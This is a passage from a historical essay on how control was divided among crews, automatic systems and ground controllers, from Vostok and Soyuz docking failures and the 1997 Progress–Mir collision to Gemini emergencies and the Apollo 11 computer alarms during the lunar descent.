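They then had to decide who should hold the code. *Red Star in Orbit* recounts that the doctors planned to radio it up if the autopilot failed. Korolev objected that the radio was more likely to fail than the autopilot. One electrical fault could also have disabled both. The engineers put the code in a sealed envelope inside the cabin.

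Gagarin knew the code before launch, so he didn't need the envelope. Oleg Ivanovsky, who had overseen the construction of the spacecraft, said in an interview for *First Man in Space* (Isachenkov, 2011) that he was too nervous to follow the protocol and whispered the digits, 1-2-5, while escorting Gagarin to the capsule. Gagarin replied that his instructor had already told him. Gerovitch also reports that two people independently gave Gagarin the code, so that he wouldn't waste time on the envelope in an emergency. By launch, opening the lock would have required little more than remembering the code. The flight went ahead on automatic control, and cosmonauts on later Vostok flights steered by hand without trouble.

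### Voskhod 2: steering from across the seats

The cosmonauts saw those flights as proof that people could work in orbit, while the engineers saw them as proof that the automation was reliable. When the engineers rebuilt Vostok as Voskhod to carry more people, they moved the hand controller and optical sight to the left of the commander's seat to make room for other equipment.

Pavel Belyayev and Alexei Leonov flew Voskhod 2 in March 1965. Beforehand, Belyayev had asked Korolev whether they might try manual control. Chertok (2011), in *Rockets and People*, gives Korolev's answer as "No, under no circumstances." (Boris Chertok was one of Korolev's deputies and a leading designer of control systems, and this is his memoir.)

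The automatic attitude system failed when it was time to return. An error in its mathematical model made working thrusters look faulty, so the system shut them down. Because the spacecraft was not correctly oriented, a safety device like Mercury's blocked the retrorocket. Ground control ordered the crew to steer by hand.

The crew could not orient the spacecraft from their seats. Belyayev took off his helmet and lay across both seats to reach the controls, while Leonov held him by the torso to keep him from floating in front of the sight. They then had to sit down again before firing the engine, because their weight affected the craft's balance. This took 30 or 40 seconds, and rechecking the orientation took a few more. A spacecraft in low orbit passes over more than seven kilometres of ground every second, so the delay alone moved the landing point by roughly 200 to 300 kilometres. They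 landed in thick forest and spent two nights in the snow before rescuers reached them.

Manual control probably saved both men, and the cabin layout was the main reason for the poor landing. The investigators said this in their draft and also criticised the crew for breaking rules. The final report left out the criticisms of the cabin and the crew because each side had agreed to drop its complaint if the other did.

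### What the engineers and the cosmonauts argued

The argument grew sharper over Soyuz, a larger craft that could dock with another in orbit. The engineers wanted to keep automatic control as the normal mode and the crew as a backup. An automatic craft could make test flights with nobody aboard, which was safer and saved time and money on the ground. (They later flew Buran, the Soviet shuttle, without a crew too.) Automatic control also reduced the training a crew needed, so engineers and scientists could go. Feoktistov called a person who only steered "an unjustifiable luxury". Chertok thought a good engineer could control a spacecraft as well as a pilot could, because everything happened more slowly than in an aircraft and there was always time to think.

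The cosmonauts replied that designers could not automate responses to events they had not foreseen, whereas a person could improvise and make repairs. They wanted designers to decide the crew's role first and then build the machine around it. Vladimir Komarov's flight on Soyuz 1 in 1967 gave them a good example. Several systems failed, and he oriented the craft by a method he invented during the flight. He died because the parachute system then failed too and he could not override it manually.

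Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that attempts to make Soyuz fully automatic had put the Soviet Union two or three years behind the United States. He was not a neutral observer, since most of his trainees were pilots.

The engineers won most of these disputes, largely because of how the programme was organised. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of NASA. Korolev's bureau designed the spacecraft and had a large say in choosing the crews, planning the missions and controlling the flights, while the Air Force trained the cosmonauts. The bureau left cosmonauts out of the design work, although aircraft designers regularly consulted test pilots. Cosmonaut training was meant to produce predictable behaviour and, according to the manual, "the main method of training is repetition".

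### How two spacecraft dock

Docking tested both arguments, because it happens faster than most things in orbit and two objects can hit each other. One craft is usually passive and the other does the manoeuvring. The sequence goes roughly like this:

1. Ground controllers time the launch or adjust the orbits to bring the two craft close together. On one early Soyuz mission they aimed for 20 kilometres and could accept a launch delay of only one second.
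2. Radio equipment on the two craft locks on. It measures their distance, direction and closing speed, and the automatic system fires thrusters to steer and slow the active craft. The Soviet system was called Igla, and a later one was called Kurs.
3. Over the last few hundred metres the active craft lines up with the docking port. If a pilot does this by hand, he looks through an optical sight or at a television picture and has to judge from the target's shape and size how it is turned and how fast it is approaching.
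4. The craft touch and latch together.

A spacecraft's closing speed has to fall as it nears its target. A cautious American guideline sets the speed at a thousandth of the distance per second, or one metre a second at one kilometre. A Soviet pilot could stop an approach, and had to if the pressure in the thruster supply fell below a set level. But he usually needed permission from the ground to try a manual approach after an automatic one failed.

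### Soyuz 3, and why the engineers blamed themselves

Soviet engineers had already docked two pairs of uncrewed spacecraft automatically when test pilot Georgy Beregovoy took off in Soyuz 3 in October 1968 to dock by hand with the uncrewed Soyuz 2. The automatic Igla system brought him to within about 40 metres of Soyuz 2 in darkness, on his first orbit.

Soyuz 2 carried four lights, and Beregovoy was supposed to work out its position from the trapezoid they formed. He saw the lights but did not realise that the two craft were almost upside down relative to each other. The automatic approach had used 30 kilograms of propellant, and he used more than 40 in two minutes. When he came out into sunlight, he saw the problem, spent three minutes trying to correct it, and gave up. The pressure in the thruster system was down to 110 atmospheres, below the 135 at which he had instructions to stop.

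Some of this was his own fault. He told the investigators that he had snagged the control stick while getting a camera out of a bag, which set the craft spinning. But he also said that the slightest touch of the stick moved the craft, and that the simulator had not shown him the antenna he could have used to tell which way up Soyuz 2 was. He had also been weightless for only minutes, and he needed half a day to adjust.

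Chertok told his colleagues that they were to blame for planning such a test. He writes that they had made the pilot the "decisive yet least reliable link in the control loop". This is fairly strong evidence, because Chertok's own department had designed the controls and could easily have blamed Beregovoy, as Feoktistov and others did.

For Soyuz 4, in January 1969, the planners gave the pilot a day to adjust and scheduled the docking in daylight. Vladimir Shatalov had practised it 800 times on a simulator. Igla flew the approach, then Shatalov took over for the last part and docked successfully. The minister responsible had wanted an automatic docking, but the bureau's new chief designer, Vasily Mishin, insisted on showing that the manual system was usable.

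### Soyuz 15, Soyuz 25 and the changing rule

In August 1974, the automatic system on Soyuz 15 failed as the craft approached the Salyut 3 space station. It got the distance wrong and accelerated when it should have braked, and the craft nearly hit the station. A second automatic attempt ended in another dangerous flyby. The crew asked to try manually, but ground control refused because the craft was short of propellant, and the crew returned to Earth.

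The engineers said the crew should have recognised the fault at once and taken over. The trainers replied that this fault was not on the list of emergencies and that nobody had prepared the crew for it. Officials reprimanded both cosmonauts, who never flew again. Gerovitch blames the design, which had left the crew watching passively until they were suddenly needed. In terms of the expected-value comparison, the engineers had assumed a high chance of a rescue (d) but had done little to raise it.

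Afterwards, mission control set up a group to write emergency rendezvous procedures, and pilots became responsible for flying the last 200 to 300 metres. That rule lasted about three years. In October 1977 the crew of Soyuz 25 approached the Salyut 6 station and, just before contact, thought they were facing its underside. They turned away and tried several more times without success. They had been looking at the docking port, but from a slightly different angle than any they had seen on the simulator. After this, the planners made automatic docking the norm and allowed the crew to take over only if it failed.

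Each of these changes was a response to the most recent failure. One or two flights are weak evidence for reassigning control, and in both cases much of the trouble came from the training.

The arrangement adopted after Soyuz 25 had some success. NASA reports that a Soyuz began to swing sideways during its final approach to the Mir space station in October 1994 and that the crew docked it by hand. Spacefacts' *Resident Crews of the Mir* reports that Vasily Tsibliyev also docked by hand in February 1997, when his Soyuz was slightly misaligned a few metres from the station. Both crews were aboard the craft they were steering and had only a short distance to cover.

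### Waiting for the ground

Soviet designers gave every critical system three independent means of control: automatic, by radio from the ground, and manual. The cosmonaut needed permission from the ground for any critical action, so much of the debate over human versus automatic control was about whether the cosmonaut or ground controllers should have authority.

In October 1969 the Igla automatic rendezvous system failed on Soyuz 8 when it was about a kilometre from Soyuz 7. The crew asked for permission to approach manually, and while they waited for an answer the two craft drifted three kilometres apart. The next day controllers brought them back within sight of each other, but the crew had no instrument to measure distance or closing speed and could not dock. Chertok thought the cosmonauts had done nothing wrong, because his engineers had not given them the equipment they needed.

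Ground control could also act too slowly, even when it had full authority and some of its staff knew it should intervene. In May 1973 an uncrewed space station began wasting propellant soon after launch because exhaust from its thrusters was disturbing the sensors that controlled them. A specialist at a tracking station in the Soviet Far East noticed, but he had to report it by coded telegram, and the station had gone around the Earth by the time the telegram arrived. At the control centre in Crimea, two engineers saw the same problem on the telemetry tapes. The telephone was broken, so they ran to the next building. The flight director hesitated before ordering the thrusters off, and the order came two minutes after the station had passed out of radio range. When it came back, its tanks were empty and the station was lost.

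Leonov had avoided this kind of delay in 1965. During his spacewalk from Voskhod 2, his suit swelled so much that he could not get back into the airlock. The rules required him to report the problem and wait for instructions. He lowered the suit's pressure without asking and climbed in head first, which was also against the rules.

### The Progress–Mir collision

By the 1990s, uncrewed Progress cargo craft were supplying Mir and normally docked using Kurs, an automatic system from Ukraine. Its price rose steeply after the Soviet Union broke up, and every Progress used up one set. Russia already had a manual backup called TORU, and officials wanted to know whether it could replace Kurs.

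With TORU, a cosmonaut on Mir used two hand controllers to steer the approaching Progress by radio while watching video from a television camera on the spacecraft's nose. *Collision in Space*, an analysis by a NASA spatial perception laboratory, explains that crews had previously taken manual control at 200 metres or less. If Kurs failed more than a kilometre out, the flight rules required them to call off the docking.

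On 4 March 1997 controllers had Tsibliyev, by then Mir's commander, take over the Progress at eight kilometres. No picture appeared on his screen. He broke off the docking and steered it clear using what the crew could see through the windows. They guessed that it had missed the station by 30 to 200 metres.

One suspected cause was interference from the Kurs radar, so controllers switched it off for the next test, on 25 June, to protect the picture. Kurs also measured distance and closing speed, and without it Tsibliyev had neither figure. The crew had hand-held laser rangefinders but couldn't see the Progress from a window when they needed to.

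Tsibliyev had to judge the Progress's speed from how fast Mir grew on his screen. He took over at a distance of about six kilometres. At the planned closing speed of five metres a second, Mir would have looked about 5% bigger after a minute. At the actual speed of about 6.5 metres a second, it looked about 7% bigger. He would have had to notice this difference on a blurred, low-contrast screen. The Progress was also coming from above, so Mir appeared against moving clouds. According to NASA's *Progress Collision*, Tsibliyev later said that Mir "looked very similar to the clouds below it".

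Other things made the task harder. Controllers had told him to save fuel, which discouraged braking. The Progress could speed up when he tilted it to keep Mir in view. He had last trained on a simulator four months earlier, and he had had two days off since. His pay also depended on completing the planned tasks.

He realised that the Progress was coming too fast when it was about 250 metres away, about a minute before impact. He braked continuously and tried to steer it past. The seven-tonne craft struck the solar panels and hull of the Spektr module at about three metres a second and punctured the hull. This was the first time a collision had made an orbiting spacecraft lose air.

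The crew had about 28 minutes before they would have to abandon the station. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, had seen the impact through a window, so they knew which module was leaking. They cut and disconnected the cables running through its hatch and closed it after 11 minutes. This saved the station but cut off Spektr's solar panels, which left Mir with about half its power, according to SpaceNews' *A frightening moment in the history of manned spaceflight occurred*. Mir was also spinning, and its computer was down. The American astronaut on board, Michael Foale, estimated the spin by holding his thumb up against the stars, and controllers in Moscow fired Mir's engines to stop it. *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR* (1997) reports that a spacewalk in August reconnected two of the four lost panels.

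*Collision in Space* lists three immediate causes: the high initial speed, Tsibliyev's late recognition of it, and his final manoeuvre. It does not divide the blame between him and the people who planned the test. Tsibliyev can be faulted for never trying to break off the docking. Later simulations showed that the Progress would have missed Mir in many cases, including one in which he did nothing. He had also bumped Mir in a Soyuz in January 1994, though the European Space Agency traces that to a switch in the wrong position, which had disabled one of his two hand controllers.

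The case against the planners is stronger. They had switched off a working automatic system, which also took away the pilot's instruments. They did this after a near miss in a similar test, and at a distance far beyond any at which TORU had been used successfully. Manual control was itself the hazard, because the pilot could not see what he needed to until it was too late. Shatalov's crew had also lacked those two measurements in 1969, but they had only failed to dock.

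Investigators later had other cosmonauts try a similar approach on the TORU simulators in Russia. Some missed the docking port, some hit the station, and only one braked in time and docked. According to one account, he succeeded "because to some extent, he ignored the instructions". Many of the runs simulated a Progress that was harder to steer than the real one had been, so the results probably exaggerate the difficulty.

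## Gemini and the design of Apollo: crew, computer and mission control (1961–1968)

NASA's first flights pushed its designers towards manual control, the opposite direction from Soviet designers. Automatic equipment had failed on most of Mercury's crewed orbital flights, and the astronauts had steered by hand. In Gemini, the two-seat spacecraft that followed, NASA therefore made manual control the normal method for many jobs that Mercury had automated. Gemini carried ten crews in 1965 and 1966 to practise what a Moon landing would require, above all meeting and docking with another craft. According to Grimwood, Hacker and Vorzimmer's *Project Gemini* (1969), NASA timed the programme to use what it had learned from Mercury.

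Mercury's escape rocket could fire automatically if the launch rocket was failing. On Gemini, automatic equipment could stop the engines on the launch pad, but an astronaut had to pull a ring to fire the ejection seats.

In April 1965, Buzz Aldrin, who had written his doctoral thesis on the pilot's part in rendezvous, and the NASA engineer Dean Grimm reviewed Gemini's rendezvous plans. They found that radar and a computer would do almost everything, so the mission would fail if either failed. *Spirit of ’76*, a chapter of NASA's history of Gemini, recounts how Grimm persuaded the manufacturer to rig up a simulator. The first rendezvous crew flew 50 complete approaches on it and helped to write charts for working out the manoeuvres without the computer.

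Neil Armstrong and David Scott used such charts on Gemini 8 in March 1966. Before the main manoeuvre towards their target, they compared the computer's answer with those from the charts and the ground. The charts disagreed with the computer about the up-down correction. The crew blamed errors in the radar's angle readings and used the computer's answer, which worked, according to NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report, Gemini VIII* (1966). The charts depended on the same radar as the computer, so the ground's answer was the more independent check.

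### Gemini 6A: the clock that started too early

At 9:54 a.m. on 12 December 1965, the engines of the rocket carrying Walter Schirra and Thomas Stafford ignited. After 1.2 seconds, an electrical plug fell out of the base of the rocket, and the engines shut down. The plug should have come out only when the rocket rose, and its release started a cockpit clock that was meant to start at liftoff.

If the rocket had climbed even a few centimetres, it would have dropped back onto the pad with 136 tonnes of propellant in a thin metal shell. Under the ground rules, the crew should have ejected. Schirra recalled in Smithsonian Magazine's *Riding the Titan II* that a light indicated liftoff and that he heard from the blockhouse that the clock had started. The clock and the call both depended on the plug, and the light probably did too, so these signs may have amounted to a single piece of evidence.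 But neither he nor Stafford had felt any movement, and Schirra knew from his Mercury flight what a liftoff felt like. He calmly reported that the fuel pressure was falling and did not pull the ejection ring.

In the expected-value comparison, pulling the ejection ring would have been a mistaken override with serious consequences. The seats accelerated the astronauts at more than 20 times the force of gravity, and Stafford thought that even a prepared astronaut might be badly hurt. Three days later the same rocket took both men up to meet Gemini 7 for the first true rendezvous in orbit.

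Before that flight, engineers had found and cleared a second fault. Months earlier, technicians had left a plastic dust cover inside part of an engine, and on 12 December this had made the thrust begin to fall before the plug came out, so that attempt would have failed anyway. AmericaSpace's *Of Minds & Men* (2013) reports that Schirra later wrote that he would probably have ejected had he known about the falling thrust. Better information would probably have led him to a worse choice. His decision was sound on the evidence he had, but it also owed something to luck, and perhaps to how little either man wanted to use the ejection seats.

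### Gemini 8: looking for the fault in the wrong spacecraft

Unlike Schirra, who had to decide whether anything had happened, Armstrong and Scott knew that something was happening but not what was causing it. They had docked with an Agena, an uncrewed rocket stage that served as their target, and the docked vehicles had flown steadily for 27 minutes. The times below are from the mission report and count from launch.

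| Time (h:min:s) | What happened | What the crew saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00:26 | Gemini's thruster 8 fired for about five seconds, stopped for four, then fired again | Scott noticed a roll of 5 degrees a second on a display; neither man felt or heard anything |
| 7:00:38 | The roll reached about 15 degrees a second | Armstrong switched on Gemini's attitude control and stopped the roll, which came back when he released the hand controller |
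| 7:02:37 | Thruster 8 stopped | They had nearly five quiet minutes to look for the cause |
| 7:07:20 | Thruster 8 fired again | They switched the Agena's attitude control off, on and off again, with no effect |
| 7:15:12 | The two craft separated | Armstrong had first slowed the rotation to avoid a collision |
| 7:15:29 | Gemini was rolling at 30 degrees a second | They now knew that the fault was in their own craft |
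| 7:16:25 | The spin was building towards about 300 degrees a second | With the hand controller apparently dead and vertigo starting, they turned on the reentry thrusters |

The reentry thrusters did not respond at first because the control electronics had lost power. The crew cut off the main thrusters at the circuit breakers, which finally stopped thruster number 8, and switched to a mode that bypassed the electronics. They needed several more minutes to stop the spin. They then tested the thrusters one at a time and found the faulty one in seconds.

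The crew had good reasons to suspect the Agena. Gemini's attitude control was switched off when the trouble began, but an electrical short fired one of its thrusters anyway. No instrument showed which thrusters were firing. The crew also saw a plume from one of the Agena's thrusters when they thought they had turned that system off. However, NASA recounts that Armstrong noticed Gemini's propellant had fallen below 30%, which suggested that the fault was in Gemini.

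The crew detected the failure within seconds, took about a quarter of an hour to identify it, and corrected it within minutes of knowing where it was. They identified it only by undocking, which also removed the Agena's steadying mass and let the spin grow much faster. The telemetry recorded which thrusters were firing, but the craft had just passed out of range of the tracking station in Madagascar. With contact, a controller might have spotted the fault well before the crew undocked.

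### A computer for a crew to command

In August 1961, NASA awarded the first major Apollo contract, for a guidance system and its computer, to the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Mindell points out that the laboratory had spent the 1950s on guidance for nuclear missiles and had never built a computer for a human user. *Apollo on board guidance history* (2018), a reposted account by the MIT engineer David Hoag, traces the laboratory's approach to a 1957 Air Force study of a 150-kilogram uncrewed spacecraft that would navigate itself. Richard Battin, who had worked on that design, told Universe Today that the team knew no way to do the Apollo job except to model it on "our Mars probe".

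The laboratory's preference for self-contained navigation became the first of Apollo's design rules. Nevins (1970), in *Man-Machine Design for the Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control System-Revisited*, lists four from about 1961:

- The system should be able to complete the mission with no help from the ground.
- It should use people wherever they could simplify or improve on an automatic sequence.
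- It should give the pilot adequate displays and ways to control the guidance.
- One crew member should be able to do everything needed to get home from any point.

The astronauts and some of the engineers wanted dials and meters like those in an aircraft. In the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *Human-Machine Interface* (2001), Ramon Alonso recalls that he and his colleagues instead built a simple panel with a keypad and three rows of digits to show visitors that the computer worked. Each command consisted of a numbered "verb" and a numbered "noun". Visitors objected that this was not serious, scientific or military enough, and Battin said the astronauts would not understand it. Nobody found anything better that would fit in the space, and Scott later praised the design because it let the crew tell what was going on.

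The astronauts had more say over what the panel displayed. Engineers proposed three numbers for each phase of flight, such as speed and rate of descent, and the astronaut office argued over them and approved the final set.

In the finished system, the crew selected a numbered program for a task, such as preparing an engine burn, and the computer did the calculations and the steering. Commands paired a numbered verb with a numbered noun. Verb 16 with noun 36, for example, displayed the mission clock and kept it updated. A steady display was for information, while a flashing verb and noun meant the crew had to enter data or accept or reject the computer's calculations.

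### The proceed key

The astronaut accepted by pressing a key marked PRO, for "proceed". The key's most important use came five seconds before a major engine burn, when the computer flashed verb 99, a request for permission to ignite. The computer had already calculated the burn and turned the spacecraft to the right attitude, but the engine stayed off unless someone pressed PRO.

This was an early approval prompt, a request for a person's permission before a particular action. It put a human in the loop at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but only at chosen moments. *Apollo and Automation*, an essay on Mindell's book *Digital Apollo* (2008), mentions an early argument that astronauts should approve every instruction before the computer carried it out. Apollo adopted checkpoints instead, which the essay compares to the way programmers now approve an AI agent's riskier commands. Approving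 every instruction was never practical, because the computer ran too many of them. According to NASA, handling a keystroke took about 3,600 operations a second at peak, for up to a tenth of a second. An astronaut approving one operation a second would have needed up to six minutes to let the computer register a single key.

A person approving an action can catch only the errors they have the information to detect, and the panel had room for only three numbers. The crew would have approved a wrong number that looked plausible unless they had another figure to compare it with. They usually had one, from backup charts or the ground, as on Gemini 8.

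The computer checked the crew far less. Fred Martin, one of the programmers, remembered people saying that an astronaut "could kill himself with a pencil if he wanted to". Memory was so limited that designers had to choose between more functions and more error checks. Cline Frasier recalled that the astronauts generally chose the functions and said they would take care of the rest.

In December 1968, on the way home from the Moon, Jim Lovell of Apollo 8 meant to enter star number 01 but instead called up program 01, a prelaunch program. This overwrote part of the computer's memory, including its record of the spacecraft's position. Mindell writes that NASA had sworn no astronaut would make this mistake. Nevins describes the crew member as very tired. The crew carried data and procedures for reloading the memory, so they lost only time. An extra prompt asking Lovell to confirm would probably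 have caught the error.

### Mission control and the rules written in advance

By the time Apollo flew, controllers in Houston were doing much of the work that the MIT engineers had designed for the crew. Astronauts could navigate between the Earth and the Moon by using a sextant to measure the angle between a star and the horizon, but Nevins reports that on normal missions this was only a backup in case communication was lost. The controllers instead worked out the spacecraft's position from radio tracking and sent it up to the computer.

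The reasons were mostly practical. A crew could see a sudden failure at once, but a slowly drifting sensor looked normal from inside the spacecraft. Nevins explains that only ground controllers could detect the drift, by comparing long runs of spacecraft data with their own tracking. They could also call on hundreds of specialists at the contractors, and keep watch while all three astronauts slept or two of them walked on the Moon. Nevins thought this much support would be impractical for several missions at once, and that spacecraft so distant that signals took minutes to arrive would have to operate without it.

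Because the crew, the computer and mission control shared authority, NASA used mission rules to settle who could decide what. To avoid arguments during an emergency, the people involved agreed before each flight how to respond to particular failures, what evidence was enough to act on, and who could give the order, including the order to abort.

Gemini 8's crew used about three-quarters of the reentry thrusters' propellant to stop the spin. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the rules required an immediate return once the crew had used these thrusters. They would be the craft's only means of steering after the retrorockets fired, because it would then shed the section that carried its main thrusters. The planned three-day flight ended in under 11 hours, without Scott's spacewalk and with only two of ten experiments done. The remaining propellant was enough for reentry, so the crew might have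 been able to stay up longer, but a spacewalk that another crew could do would not have justified the risk.

Gemini 6A shows how such a rule can fail. Under the rule, the clock counted as proof of liftoff, and Schirra was right to disregard the rule. A rule requiring a second sign of liftoff from an independent source would have led to the same decision without depending on his nerve.

Rules also had to cover who could change the computer's data. On Gemini 8, controllers were supposed to warn the crew before sending up instructions for the return, so that the crew could set the computer to receive them. Because a tracking ship was about to lose contact, the controllers sent the data without enough warning. The crew then saw the time to retrofire counting up instead of down and could not tell whether the computer had been in the right mode. A second transmission, through another ship, corrected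 the problem. Analysis after the flight showed that the mode had been correct.

### Status and engineering

Mindell argues that the pilots' concern for their profession's standing also shaped these disputes. His best evidence is that NASA renamed the three Apollo crew positions. The pilot, co-pilot and systems engineer became the commander, command module pilot and lunar module pilot, although the last would fly the lander only as a backup. No engineering reason explains the new titles. There was also a political motive, since NASA's head, James Webb, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had argued that people in space captured the world's imagination in a way that machines alone did not.

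But there were also strong engineering reasons to give the crew real authority. Nevins writes that limits on weight, volume and power meant that a single failure in Apollo's systems could disable a great deal, so someone had to watch the main system and its backups and be ready to switch between them. People were also better than the computers of the time at recognising stars and landmarks. Nevins belonged to the laboratory that built the computer, so he had less reason than a test pilot to overstate the astronauts' importance, although his speciality was the link between crew and machine.

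When there was good evidence about which method worked better, status did not decide who or what did the job. MIT, the group with the most professional pride at stake in navigation, had built its design around a spacecraft that needed nobody on the ground, but NASA gave the routine work to the ground once tracking had proved itself. Armstrong likewise trusted the computer's rendezvous solution over his own charts. Status probably counted for more where the evidence was thin, as it was for a landing that nobody had yet attempted. Spitzmiller, in *Book Review*, written for the National Space Society, detects a slight bias towards the machine in *Digital Apollo*, which is a reason for caution where Mindell plays down what the pilots contributed.

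Nevins expected people to remain hard to replace for another five to ten years. He also expected their work to become more purely supervisory as components became smaller and more reliable. If engineering was the main reason Apollo's crews had so much authority, later crews with better computers should have needed less authority.

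## The Apollo landings: how crews and computers shared the descent (1969–1972)

Before July 1969 nobody had flown the last 50,000 feet down to the Moon, so nobody knew from experience how much of the descent a pilot should fly. By December 1972 six crews had landed. Each time, two astronauts stood in the lunar module while a third stayed in orbit. The commander chose the landing spot and judged whether to continue. The lunar module pilot worked the computer's keypad and read its numbers aloud so the commander could keep looking out of the window.

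The crew and the computer divided control differently at different heights during the descent, which took only about 12 minutes. *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo* (Eppler, 2019), a study meant to help the designers of NASA's next lunar landers, lists some of the contradictory misconceptions about who flew, including that the crew did all the flying, that they did none of it, that the computer flew, and that ground controllers did.

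### Five programs for one descent

The computer had a numbered program for each stage. P63, the braking program, started at about 50,000 feet and slowed the craft from orbital speed. It ran for about eight and a half minutes, mostly with the engine pointing forwards and the crew facing the sky. The computer did all the steering and controlled the throttle. The crew approved the engine's ignition with the proceed key, compared the main computer's figures with a simpler backup's, and checked the landing radar. The computer could not use the radar's measurements until the crew and ground controllers had accepted them.

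At about 7,000 feet, P64, the approach program, tipped the craft towards upright, and the commander saw the landing site for the first time. His window had matching scales of degrees on its inner and outer panes. He moved his head until the two scales lined up, his crewmate read out an angle from the computer, and he looked along that angle to see where the craft was heading. If he disliked the spot, he nudged the hand controller to move the target, and the computer steered towards the new one. On the early flights, each nudge moved the target half a degree forwards or back, or two degrees to the side.

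P64 normally ended about 30 metres above the ground, according to Charles Stark Draper Laboratory's *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance* (1971). The landing itself had three programs. The table shows who or what controlled each part of the job.

| Program | Landing spot | Tilt of the craft | Throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| P63, braking | Stored target | Computer | Computer |
| P64, approach | Stored target, which the commander can shift | Computer | Computer |
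| P65, automatic landing | Target left by P64 | Computer | Computer |
| P66, rate of descent | Commander | Commander, through the autopilot | Computer, at the descent rate the commander sets |
| P67, full manual | Commander | Commander | Commander |

P65 stopped all sideways movement and lowered the craft at three feet a second until touchdown. Ragsdale reports in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* that no crew landed with P65; all six used P66.

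In P66 the commander tilted the craft with a stick in his right hand, which pointed some of the engine's thrust sideways and moved the craft across the ground. When he let go, the autopilot held the tilt. With his left hand he clicked a switch up or down, and each click changed the rate of descent by one foot a second. The computer calculated the thrust needed for that rate. If he tilted the craft by 16 degrees, it lost about 4% of its upward thrust, and the computer opened the throttle to compensate. The computer also allowed for the craft getting lighter as it burned fuel.

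Popular accounts call this manual control, and so did NASA's own reports. Don Eyles, who programmed much of the landing software at MIT, calls it "semi-manual" in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004). That term is more accurate, because the commander never worked the throttle and his stick only sent requests to the autopilot. Eppler found it hard to work out what commanders meant when they said they had landed manually. A fully manual mode, P67, existed, but Ragsdale reports that NASA gave up on it before Apollo 11 because simulations showed it was too much work for the pilot.

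### The alarms on Apollo 11

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin started their descent on 20 July 1969. About three minutes after ignition, Armstrong saw that they were passing landmarks two or three seconds early, which meant they would land roughly three miles past their target. He then turned the craft face up so that the radar could detect the ground. Aldrin called up a display comparing the radar's height reading with the computer's estimate, and the radar reading was 2,900 feet lower. Just over five minutes after ignition, a warning light came on and the computer showed the code 1202.

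The code meant that the computer had more work than it could finish in time. Eyles traces the overload to the rendezvous radar, which the crew would need for finding the command module again. They had it switched on in case of an abort. Two electrical supplies connected with it ran at the same frequency but out of step with each other, so the circuits that measured the antenna's two angles sent the computer a stream of meaningless counts. At worst there were 6,400 a second for each angle, and each took 11.7 microseconds to process:

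**2 × 6,400 × 0.0000117 seconds ≈ 0.15 seconds of work every second**

That is 15% of the computer's time, though tests after the flight showed that the real maximum was a little over 13%. The braking program had about 13% of the computer's time to spare once the radar was working, but 10% or less when Aldrin's extra display was also running.

Every two seconds the computer began a new round of navigation, steering and throttle calculations. It now often had to start one round before it had finished the last. Each unfinished round continued to take up memory. The computer had room for eight jobs at once, only five of which could do the heavier calculations. When memory ran out, the computer raised the alarm and restarted itself.

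About a year earlier, the MIT programmers had been asked to make the landing software survive a computer restart, mainly in case of hardware trouble. Their programs therefore recorded safe points from which to resume. After a restart, the computer resumed the newest round of guidance from its last safe point, discarded older unfinished rounds, and dropped any work the programmers had not marked as vital. Dropping this work, which included Aldrin's display, freed enough computing time to keep flying. He called the display up again and got a second 1202 alarm 40 seconds after the first. He noticed the connection and told Houston, which offered to watch the displayed figure for him.

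This remedy stopped working in P64, the approach program. P64 had to allow for the commander shifting the landing target, so its essential work left less than 10% of the computer's time free, and a restart had no optional work left to drop. Three more alarms came within about 40 seconds, the last with the craft below 800 feet.

### How Houston knew to continue

The crew did not know what the code meant. Aldrin later recalled being "very much in the dark", and Armstrong, with some urgency in his voice, asked Houston for a reading. Twenty-seven seconds after he reported the alarm, Houston told them they could continue.

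Mission control could answer that fast because it had recently misjudged a similar alarm. *The First Lunar Landing* (Jones, 1995), an annotated transcript with crew comments, cites flight director Gene Kranz's account of the last simulation before the flight, in which controllers aborted the landing unnecessarily after a 1201 alarm. Kranz had his team study the alarms, and they concluded that 1202 was acceptable unless it came too often or the craft strayed from its path. When 1202 appeared on the real flight, the 26-year-old guidance officer, Steve Bales, called "go" with the support of two back-room specialists, Jack Garman of NASA and Russ Larson of MIT.

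None of them knew what was causing it. Engineers had found the mismatched power supplies while testing an earlier lunar module, and had documented the problem without correcting it. George Silver, an MIT engineer and one of the few people who remembered, was watching the landing on television at home. His explanation reached the MIT representatives in Houston the next morning, less than an hour before the crew left the Moon. Bales's rule worked without Silver's explanation because it depended on whether the craft was still flying correctly, which Bales could see.

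An abort would have been a mistaken override with serious consequences. NASA had already made that mistake in a simulator rehearsal, which reduced the chance of making it in flight (f in the expected-value comparison). But nobody had told Aldrin, the systems specialist on board, about the alarms, and he considered this a flaw in communications.

### Past the crater

Armstrong would normally have studied the ground during P64, but the alarms kept him and Aldrin looking at their instruments, and he could not examine the landing area properly until they were below 2,000 feet. He then saw that the craft was heading for a large crater surrounded by boulders, some two or three metres across. He first thought of landing just short of it, since rocks from a big crater would interest scientists, but realised he could not stop in time.

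At about 650 feet, Armstrong took over control of the craft's tilt. It had been leaning back 18 degrees to brake, and he reduced this to about five so that it kept most of its forward speed and flew on over the crater. About ten seconds later, at a little over 400 feet, he clicked the descent switch and entered P66. This lightened the computer's load, and the alarms stopped. He took over when he did because of the boulders, although Aldrin says they had planned to do so at about 500 feet anyway. The boulders also determined where Armstrong went next and how long he took.

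He spent more than two minutes in P66. Below 100 feet the exhaust blew a sheet of dust outwards across the ground, which made it hard for him to judge his sideways movement. He landed gently, still drifting left at about two feet a second.

By Jones's figures, the craft had about 670 pounds of usable fuel left, enough for 45 seconds. The radio calls of "60 seconds" and "30 seconds" make the margin sound smaller because they counted down to an earlier deadline, when Armstrong would have had to either abort or land within 20 seconds. It was still the smallest margin of the six landings, since the other commanders all had roughly 1,100 to 1,200 pounds left. Armstrong later said that near the ground he would probably have let the engine run dry and dropped, because he calculated that the legs could take a fall from a fair height, but Paul Fjeld, a contributor to Jones's transcript, puts their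 design limit at 10 feet.

### What each of them contributed

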